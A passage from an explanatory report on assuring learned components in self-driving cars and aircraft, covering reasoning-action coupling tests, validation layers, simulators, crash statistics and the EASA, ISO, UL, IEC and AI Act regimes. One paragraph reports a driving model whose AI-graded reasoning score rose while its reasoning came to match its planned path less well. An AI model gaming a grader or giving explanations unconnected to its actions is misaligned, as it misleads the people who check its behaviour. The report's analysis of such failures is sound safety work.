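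An accurate auxiliary output therefore shows that the network contains information about the pedestrian, which helps engineers look for the cause of a failure. To support a claim about the hazard, they also need to measure how often the path responds to that information. The same is true of Waymo's planner, because it receives embeddings as well as objects. But Waymo also uses the readable objects to check the finished path, so a missed object directly affects that check.

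### Whether written reasons explain the path

NVIDIA offers the written reasons produced by its newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, as support for safety validation, and its developer guide recommends using them to diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. The written reasons can serve these purposes only if the model's path depends on them.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this in four models. They left the images unchanged, altered the text a model had written and measured how far the model's path moved. They then subtracted the movement caused by merely paraphrasing the text. For comparison, they also measured the effect of blanking the cameras. The table gives the average movement in metres.

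| Model | Text deleted | Decision in the text changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, having some text mattered more than which decision the text contained. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the content, but even changing the decision had only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting its text had barely more effect than paraphrasing it, so the model hardly needs text to plan a path, even though wrong text can influence that path. A weak response to the text makes it poor evidence of why the car acted, but isn't necessarily dangerous, since a car should follow its cameras when the text contradicts them.

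Manalu and colleagues also compared unaltered texts with the paths that accompanied them. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5, the two matched in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. The test may understate how often Alpamayo's text and path agree, because it considers only where the path ends. A car that moves right to pass a truck and then returns to its lane may end up on either side of its starting line.

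AutoVLA's good result also needs careful interpretation. Its path agrees with its text but changes little when someone reverses the decision in the text, so both probably follow from the same images and route instructions. The two could disagree in an unfamiliar scene, where engineers would most want an explanation.

NVIDIA had found a related problem while training a small Alpamayo model. Rewarding the model only for good reasoning, as graded by another AI model, raised its grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5 but reduced the agreement between its written reasoning and its planned path from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised the agreement score to 0.85. A monitor could treat disagreement as a warning, but with agreement at 0.85 it would flag about one plan in seven.

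In a third experiment, Manalu and colleagues removed from the images an object that the model's explanation had given as a reason. The new explanation no longer mentioned the object, so the explanations do depend on the scene. The new path did not always match the new explanation, but Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened. An explanation that mentions a pedestrian is therefore some evidence that the model detected the pedestrian, but not that the car will give way.

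*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) examines end-to-end driving using a kind of safety case that explicitly records "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false. For any auxiliary output, one defeater should be that the path does not depend on it. Experiments like these can test for that dependence.

### Checking the planned path

Engineers can state requirements for the network's planned path even when they can't interpret anything inside the network, because the path is a series of positions and times. For example, they can require a minimum distance from every known pedestrian. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a validation layer that checks every path against physical limits and traffic laws and stops the car from following any path that risks a collision. Waymo calls this layer "non-negotiable"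 because, as its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), even the best models "still hallucinate".

A checker can support the claim that the car will not drive into a detected obstacle, but like other monitors it cannot react to an undetected one. Waymo calls its layer independent, but according to its 2025 description, the network that plans the path also produces signals for validating it. An error in the shared networks could therefore affect both the path and its validation, and Waymo has not published how often that happens. Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone, so a checker could not use radar or laser data to find what the cameras missed.

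Waymo's layer also uses AI, so it needs its own evidence. A simple set of rules would be easier to verify but could reject sensible paths, such as the one around the puddle.

Some developers build safety into the planner instead. *DriveSafer* (2026) reports that penalizing unsafe paths during training and guiding the planner away from them during operation cut catastrophic failures on a driving benchmark by 48 percent. Guidance within the planner does not replace an independent check.

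### Simulators that generate camera images

An end-to-end network needs sensor data as input, so a closed-loop test requires a simulator that produces new images whenever the car changes course. NVIDIA's AlpaSim reconstructs scenes from recorded drives and calculates how they would look from another position. In the 75-scenario test, other road users followed their recorded movements whatever the car did. NVIDIA also excluded events in which the car strayed more than four metres from the recorded path, because the images become unreliable beyond that distance. The results may therefore omit some of the most dangerous deviations.

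Tesla has trained a network to generate the next images for all eight cameras from the previous images and the car's commands. Engineers can use it to replay an old mistake with new driving software, or to make another car cut in. Elluswamy showed a replay in which the new software gave a pedestrian more room. The simulator left out a stop sign that was in the original scene, which Elluswamy considered unimportant for this test. The same omission would invalidate a test of whether the car stops at junctions. Engineers therefore have to decide for each hazard which details the simulator must reproduce.

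At Waymo, the driver, the simulator and the "critic" that detects bad driving all derive from the same underlying model. If this model represents some kind of object poorly, the driver may misjudge it, the simulator may seldom generate it and the critic may not detect the driver's mistake. Tesla trains its simulator differently from its driving network and gives the simulator information that the driving network lacks. This reduces the risk of shared errors, but the training data for both may still lack examples of the same rare event.

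A simulator's realism is also hard to judge. Wayve says that tests in its GAIA-3 simulator closely mirror results on the road, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Counter-factual Safety in Automated Driving* found that a model trained only on positive examples could predict validation data very well and still often rate unsafe situations as safe. Safety researchers at the University of York say that engineers need to know what happens when visibility gets worse, not just that crashes and poor visibility tend to occur together.

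These gaps limit what a large number of runs can prove. Suppose a car has no collisions in 100,000 simulated encounters with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. By the zero-failure rule, its collision rate in the simulator is at most 3 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. If one real encounter in 1,000 involves something the simulator cannot reproduce, and the car might fail in all of those, the upper limit for real roads is about 10⁻³ per encounter, and a million more simulated runs would hardly change it.

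### Crash records

Road statistics avoid the problem of realism, and collecting them requires no access to the network. Waymo reports more than 200 million driverless miles by August 2026. In 2025, it reported a serious-injury crash rate less than a tenth that of human drivers. This is strong evidence about the whole service, including its maps, sensors and validation layer, but it does not show how well the planner would drive without them.

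The record is less informative about a particular hazard. If a certain kind of crash had never occurred in 200 million miles, the zero-failure rule would put an upper limit on its rate of 1.5 per 100 million miles, or about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at an average of 25 mph. This limit assumes that the software stayed the same throughout, but Waymo regularly retrains it.

Tesla's robotaxi record is much shorter. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from 34,000 to 105,000 miles. Fortune compared this with Tesla's figure for human drivers, one minor collision every 229,000 miles. The comparison is unfavourable, especially as the robotaxis had human monitors on board for most of that time, but it is rough because the two counts may not include the same kinds of crash. More recently,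 *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) reported only two incidents from mid-June to mid-July. In both, a human driver hit a stopped or parked Tesla, but one month is too short to establish a new rate.

Crash records also do not necessarily reveal causes. Early in Tesla's Austin service, TechSpot reported that the company had heavily redacted its crash reports. Without a description of what happened, engineers cannot link a crash to a hazard or check whether they had foreseen it in their analysis.

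Tesla also says that its customers' cars crash at most half as often with its driving software on as with a person driving. A letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) to the US road safety regulator disputes the company's statistics. Even if the statistics are accurate, they measure the driver and the software together, because the driver can take over at any moment. They therefore don't show how safe a car would be with nobody at the wheel.

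### When the training data belong to someone else

An integrator can download Alpamayo-1.5 and use it commercially. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the model's data sheet, lists 80,000 hours of driving video, three million written explanations and 17 public datasets as training data. Much of the video is proprietary, so an integrator cannot check it for fog or British crossings the way Gauerhof and colleagues checked their pedestrian data. The chain of suppliers can also be longer than it looks. For example, the language model inside Alpamayo-R1 was trained partly on explanations generated by DeepSeek-R1, a model from another company.

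Kuwajima and colleagues' idea of using test data as the requirements specification is useful because an integrator can write that specification, collect the data and measure the model's error rate without knowing how NVIDIA trained it. However, the test scenes must not have been in the training data, and NVIDIA's training list includes material from widely used public collections such as nuScenes, so those are not safe to test on. The data sheet also reports a score on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes that is on the training list. NVIDIA may have kept the test questions separate, but the score still measures performance on a kind of question the model saw in training. Integrators therefore need new recordings from their own cameras and roads.

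Even a good test leaves gaps that knowledge of the training data could help fill. Without that data, the integrator has less reason to expect correct answers between the tested cases, and cannot search the data for misleading shortcuts or deliberately manipulated images. If the weights can be downloaded, the integrator can at least freeze the tested version or train the model further. A model that runs on the supplier's servers may not allow either.

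The supplier's own results are a weak substitute. The data sheet's headline figures for planning accuracy match those of the 0.5-billion-parameter model in the 2025 paper, although the supplied model has about 10 billion parameters. A leftover note beside the figures reads "update the number when have 10B model". The sheet also gives other results, including one from 910 simulated scenarios, but NVIDIA tested the model only with its standard camera settings. NVIDIA tells integrators to test it further for their own use.

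A pretrained model can affect a car even if it never runs in the car. NVIDIA recommends Alpamayo 2 Super for labelling companies' own recordings and for training smaller models. If Alpamayo misses a kind of obstacle, its labels will leave that obstacle out, and a smaller model trained on them may learn to ignore it. If the test uses the same labels as correct answers, the mistake will be counted as correct. People should therefore label at least the test data for dangerous scenarios themselves, without relying on the model's labels.

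Integrators can also limit what they use such a model for. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging positions, so its own model only supplies hints to the planner. If a vehicle is on fire beside an otherwise clear lane, for example, the model can prompt the car to turn around. Engineers can analyse a missing, false or late hint like any other wrong output, and test for these errors with simulated fires. The main reason for including the model is its benefit in scenes that nobody listed, but that benefit is hard to quantify. A cautious safety case would leave it out and show that the car is acceptably safe in those scenes without the hint.

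## What standards and regulators ask for

A manufacturer that builds a learned component into an aircraft, car or machine usually has to convince someone outside the project that the product is safe. Standards and regulations determine what it has to show. The older ones assume that engineers wrote down what every part should do, and many of the newer ones are still drafts or guidance. They differ most in how much they leave to the developer when turning system requirements into model requirements.

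### Where the older aviation standards stop working

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the chain of industry standards that European rules for large airplanes point to. ARP4754A covers the development of aircraft and their systems, ARP4761 the safety assessment, DO-178C the software and DO-254 the electronic hardware. A learned component causes little difficulty at the system level, the top of this chain. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) describes the system-level objectives as "black-box" goals, which engineers can meet whatever technology is inside the component.

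The difficulties begin with the software, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. DO-178C expects developers to trace code back to requirements, but nobody can tell which requirement a particular network parameter serves. For more critical software, developers must also measure how much of the code their tests run. Every neuron takes part in processing every input to some degree, so a single test image can give 100 percent coverage of a network and prove almost nothing.

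### What EASA has published

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with "learning assurance", which applies the discipline of software development to data and training. Developers have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new and disturbed inputs. Aviation Today (2021) quoted EASA's early view that the main challenge was to guarantee adequate performance on unseen data. EASA has since developed the idea in three documents, none of which was binding law as of September 2026:

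- Issue 02 of its concept paper (March 2024) covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. EASA calls it a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance, but can refer to it when it sets conditions for a particular project.
- NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) is EASA's first proposed regulation on AI. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them by September, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.
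- Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper (June 2026) adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August.

For now, EASA accepts no learned component at assurance level A or B, and it accepts only models trained by supervised learning before they enter service. Bezzecchi and colleagues give limited experience and a lack of accepted methods as the reasons. The number of flight hours needed for testing also supports excluding levels A and B. Level C corresponds to "major" failures, which on a large airplane may occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating that rate takes 300,000 flight hours without a failure, which 100 aircraft could complete in a year at 3,000 hours each. Demonstrating the permitted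 rate for catastrophic failures takes three billion hours.

EASA also refuses to lower the assurance level of a machine-learning component just because it belongs to a larger system. This could be a problem for designs such as the runway-sign system, which combines two level D networks to reach level C.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side through tests, each of which checks the requirements at the same height. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which turns the diagram into a W. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) lists the steps. For Pai's runway-sign detector, they could look like this:

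1. **Requirements.** System engineers hand over the requirement to find the sign in at least 90 percent of images, together with the ODD.
2. **Data management.** Developers collect and label images and check that they cover the right airports, weather and light.
3. **Learning process management.** They choose the network, the loss function and the measures of performance.
4. **Model training.** They fit the network to the training data.
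5. **Learning process verification.** They test the trained model on data it has not seen. This is the middle peak of the W.
6. **Model implementation.** They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. **Inference model verification and integration.** They check the converted model and combine it with the surrounding software and hardware.
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** Reviewers who did not do the work examine the data and the training.
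9. **Requirements verification.** Testers compare the finished component with the requirements from the first step.

Developers then integrate the component with the rest of the system. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on approving machine learning, shows the W-shaped process overlapping both the V-shaped process for conventional parts and the safety assessment.

The second half of the W can reveal errors that testing the trained model cannot. For example, if developers store the detector's parameters with fewer digits to save memory, its recall could fall from 0.91 to 0.89, below the required 0.90. But a mistake in the requirement could go undetected through all nine steps, because none of them checks whether 0.90 is the right figure.

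### The evidence EASA expects

The concept paper has separate objectives for data and for learning. Developers must define quality requirements for their data, check the data against them, and measure performance on independent data that reflect the conditions of use. They must also give a generalization bound, a numerical limit on how far performance in use may fall short of measured performance. Pai's use of Hoeffding's inequality is a simple example. Developers also need evidence that the model is stable throughout the ODD, including in rare combinations of conditions.

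The last of these objectives is especially demanding. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps and suggests dividing it into multi-dimensional boxes and checking how much data each contains. Dividing ten conditions into ten ranges each gives ten billion boxes. Christensen and colleagues conclude that statistical testing alone cannot meet EASA's objectives, since no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a very large input space. For camera images, developers therefore have to argue that some boxes describe impossible conditions or that neighbouring boxes are alike, and the assessor has to judge those arguments.

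### From the safety objective to the performance requirement

Pai found in 2025 that the available guidance did not explain how to derive a valid performance requirement from a safety objective, which measure to use or what values to accept. EASA's most recent guidance at that time was the 2024 concept paper. Pai also noted that regulatory publications already proposed linking safety objectives to performance measures. Pai expected this link to become mandatory, which would require developers to make it without guidance on how to do so.

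EASA's accounts of the newer texts do not describe one either. In its summary of NPA 2025-07, EASA promises detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it adds that organisations will have to "define measurable performance indicators", which leaves the choice of indicator to them. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) suggests questions to put to applicants, including how their evidence is "linked to the safety assessment". This is the right question, but applicants have to work out the answer, for example with a derivation like Pai's. EASA also acknowledges in the paper that requirements passed down from the system may not fully describe a learned component's behaviour.

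### ARP6983 and the handover to developers

Industry is writing its own standard, called ARP6983 by the US-based SAE International and ED-324 by its European partner EUROCAE. Publication has slipped repeatedly. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date for a first public version, and the committee later aimed for June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

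SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, defines a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models together with the data processing they need in order to run, which is almost exactly a learned component. Engineers keep using the existing system and safety standards above the level of the constituent and follow the new standard below it. They derive an ODD for the constituent from the system's ODD, use it to specify the data, and then train the model and implement it on the target hardware.

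The draft covers only models trained by supervised learning that do not keep learning in operation, and only up to level C. If the hazard assessment calls for a higher level, developers cannot use the standard. The standard would cover Pai's warning system, whose failures are minor, but not a similar detector whose errors could cause a catastrophe. Reinforcement learning is left for later, and EUROCAE plans a report on it for mid-2027. EASA's concept paper is therefore already broader than the industry standard that developers would use to comply with it.

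According to the presentation, a deployed model is software and is either correct or not, and safety in machine learning means performance at set thresholds. These two statements are consistent only if "correct" means that the model meets its threshold, since a detector that may miss one image in ten is not correct on every image. Most of the safety argument then depends on the threshold, which the system engineers above the handover point have to provide.

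In the United States, the FAA starts from individual applications instead of general rules. Its first examples include a Collins Aerospace function that uses a small neural network to suggest a cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins deliberately chose a level D function and submitted a description of the network, its ODD, the training data and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed how this evidence would satisfy the existing rules and recorded the agreement in an "issue paper". This approach gives the applicant a definite answer, but the developer of a camera-based detector can learn only part of what it needs from an agreement about cruising altitudes.

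### Road vehicles and the division of work

The car industry divides the problem among several standards. Suppose a car's emergency braking system does not brake for a pedestrian. If a memory chip failed or a programmer made a mistake, the cause falls under ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), the functional safety standard. If everything worked as designed but low sun blinded the camera, the cause falls under ISO 21448 (2022), which covers functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them.

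Under ISO 26262, engineers derive the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from a hazard's ratings for severity, exposure and controllability. The highest rating on all three gives ASIL D, and lowering one of them by a step gives ASIL C. The same braking failure can therefore get a higher ASIL in a car with no driver, because nobody can step in. For ASIL D, the standard's target for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The standard sets no such target for software, but recommends development methods according to the ASIL. Misses caused by a detector's software don't count towards the hardware target, so a car could meet it even if the detector missed one pedestrian in a hundred.

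ISO 21448 addresses that remaining risk. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, for instance by driving on public roads. They must also set an acceptance criterion, such as causing no more accidents than human drivers, and a validation target, such as a number of test hours without hazardous behaviour. Oboril and colleagues use a figure of one severe accident in 100,000 hours for human drivers. At that rate, the zero-failure rule gives a target of 300,000 test hours, or three million for a car ten times as safe. The standard requires developers to justify their criterion and target but does not set either.

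ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both standards to the internals of an AI component. Engineers refine vehicle-level safety requirements into requirements for the AI system, specify and check the datasets, analyse possible errors, and monitor the system in use. They combine the evidence in an assurance argument. If the detector missed the pedestrian because the training data contained no umbrellas, developers would use this document to find where in the process to look. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses for urgent needs and which requires less consensus than a full standard. It gives no general formula for converting a crash rate into a miss rate, so a template such as ISCaP could still be useful.

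UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers the whole autonomous product. Koopman was its principal author. Developers must present a safety case and have it assessed independently. The standard lists many topics that the case must address or give a reason for leaving out, including the quality of training data and the behaviour of learned components in unusual conditions. It does not prescribe a design method or an acceptable level of risk. Developers can use evidence from the three ISO standards in the safety case, which must also cover topics such as maintenance and the behaviour of other road users.

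### Industrial systems

IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010) is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. Each safety function, such as stopping a machine when someone enters its working area, receives a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions in continuous use, the standard requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour at SIL 1 and fewer than 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4. As in cars, engineers calculate rates for random hardware failures and rely on recommended methods for software. One table lists AI fault correction as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. That entry covers programs that repair a system's behaviour during operation, so it leaves open whether a neural network may be used to detect people in camera images.

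ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report with no binding requirements, sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers models that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. For class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For class III, no such methods are known. A very small network that engineers can check completely might belong to class I. A camera-based detector would belong to class II at best, and only if its developers can show that their additional methods suffice.

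The report also classifies AI by how it is used, from making decisions within a safety function to having no influence on safety. Engineers can reduce a model's influence on safety by isolating it behind a conventional monitor, as Morikawa and Matsubara describe. The report's successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification, so it can contain requirements. In 2025 an ISO and IEC committee was still drafting it, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

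### Safety components in European law

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as "high-risk" if it is a safety component of a regulated product that an outside body must assess. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use relevant and sufficiently representative data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act does not specify what level of accuracy would keep a product's risk acceptable.

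The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers them. Functions that only assist the user, improve performance or add convenience do not count as safety functions. A network that plans a warehouse robot's fastest route has no safety purpose, but it could still qualify under the second test if a bad route makes the robot hit a person. Developers need a hazard analysis to determine whether such a network qualifies.

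A detector that misses a pedestrian in low sun may be working exactly as its developers built it, and the definition does not make clear whether such a miss counts as a failure or malfunction. Pai would call it a failure, but the car industry wrote ISO 21448 because it did not consider such events malfunctions. If a court or authority interpreted the definition narrowly, some dangerous components would qualify only through their intended purpose.

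The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, because standards and national authorities were not ready. It moved machinery to the part of the Act that already covered aviation and cars, where most of the Act's duties do not apply directly. For machinery, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by the same date. For aviation, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components, and NPA 2025-07 is part of that work.

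In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, oppose the change for machinery. They describe a forklift whose automatic braking fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record explaining why, and argue that safeguards for such systems are now uncertain until 2028. But the duties would not have applied before August 2028 even without the change, so it adds no delay if the Commission meets its deadline. Their stronger objection is that nobody yet knows how completely the new requirements will reproduce the old ones. In the meantime, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani point out that "standards cannot replace the law", and these standards are late too.

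### The regimes side by side

| Regime and status | Requirement at the boundary | Evidence | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper and NPA 2025-07: guidance and proposal | Safety assessment, component requirements and a defined ODD | Representative data, independent tests, generalization bounds, robustness | Performance measure, its limit and the link to the safety objective |
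| ARP6983/ED-324: draft, due at the end of 2026 | System requirements for one "constituent", level C at most | Process records and test results, scaled to the assurance level | Performance thresholds |
| ISO 26262: 2018 | ASIL and safety requirements | Recommended methods for software, failure rates for hardware | How to apply software methods to a trained model |
| ISO 21448: 2022 | Acceptable risk from functional insufficiencies | Tests of known scenarios and a search for unknown ones | Acceptance criterion and amount of testing |
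| ISO/PAS 8800: 2024 | Vehicle requirements refined for the AI system | Assurance argument covering data, training, tests and use | Measures and limits |
| UL 4600: third edition, 2023 | Safety case for the whole product, including learned parts | Any evidence that withstands independent assessment | Methods and acceptable risk |
| IEC 61508: 2010 | SIL for each safety function | Recommended methods for software, failure rates for hardware | Whether and how a model can meet the SIL |
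| ISO/IEC TR 5469: 2024; TS 22440: draft in 2025 | Class of AI and its role in the safety function | Existing methods, plus additional ones for class II | Choice and justification of the additional methods |
| AI Act: duties for products from August 2028 | Safety purpose, or danger if the component fails | Risk management, data governance, logs, declared accuracy | "Appropriate" accuracy |

### Goals or prescribed methods

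Prescriptive rules specify what developers must do, such as running tests until they have executed every branch of a program. Goal-based rules specify the result and let developers choose the method. UL 4600 is strongly goal-based, and EASA's proposal is also intended to be independent of any particular technology. The software tables in IEC 61508 are closer to prescriptive rules.

The argument for setting goals rather than prescribing methods is that nobody yet knows which methods should be compulsory. The coverage rule shows that a sensible requirement can become meaningless when the technology changes. A fixed performance figure can also give the wrong result. A required recall of 0.9 would reject some safe runway-sign detectors and accept some unsafe ones, while a limit on missed signs avoids both errors.

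The drawback of this freedom is that assessors can disagree about what words such as "sufficient", "appropriate" and "representative" require. Suppose a rule limits the miss rate to 12 percent, "with adequate confidence". For the crowded scenes in the stopped-car study, an assessor who uses the normal approximation (11.0 percent) would accept the detector, while one who uses the exact calculation (15.4 percent) would reject it. In the 2026 amendment, European lawmakers warn that member states may interpret and apply the law differently if standards and guidance come too late.

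A goal-based argument can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A developer whose detector has done well on every test could easily make the same assumption. Independent assessment, which UL 4600 requires, is meant to prevent this, but it depends on assessors who understand both the model and the hazard.

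The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has a different worry about flexible rules. It told Halldale that AI should meet the same standards as any other aviation system and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Read strictly, this would exclude most neural networks, including those whose errors a simpler component can catch. Requiring AI to be as safe as other systems is easier to defend than requiring it to follow identical methods, which neural networks cannot do.

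Regulators could make assessments more consistent without prescribing a technology. They could set the confidence level and the statistical method, and require test data that the developer did not collect and results for whole encounters as well as single images. Worked examples would also help, but EUROCAE plans to publish use cases for ED-324 in mid-2027, about six months after the standard, so the first applicants may have to interpret its objectives without them.
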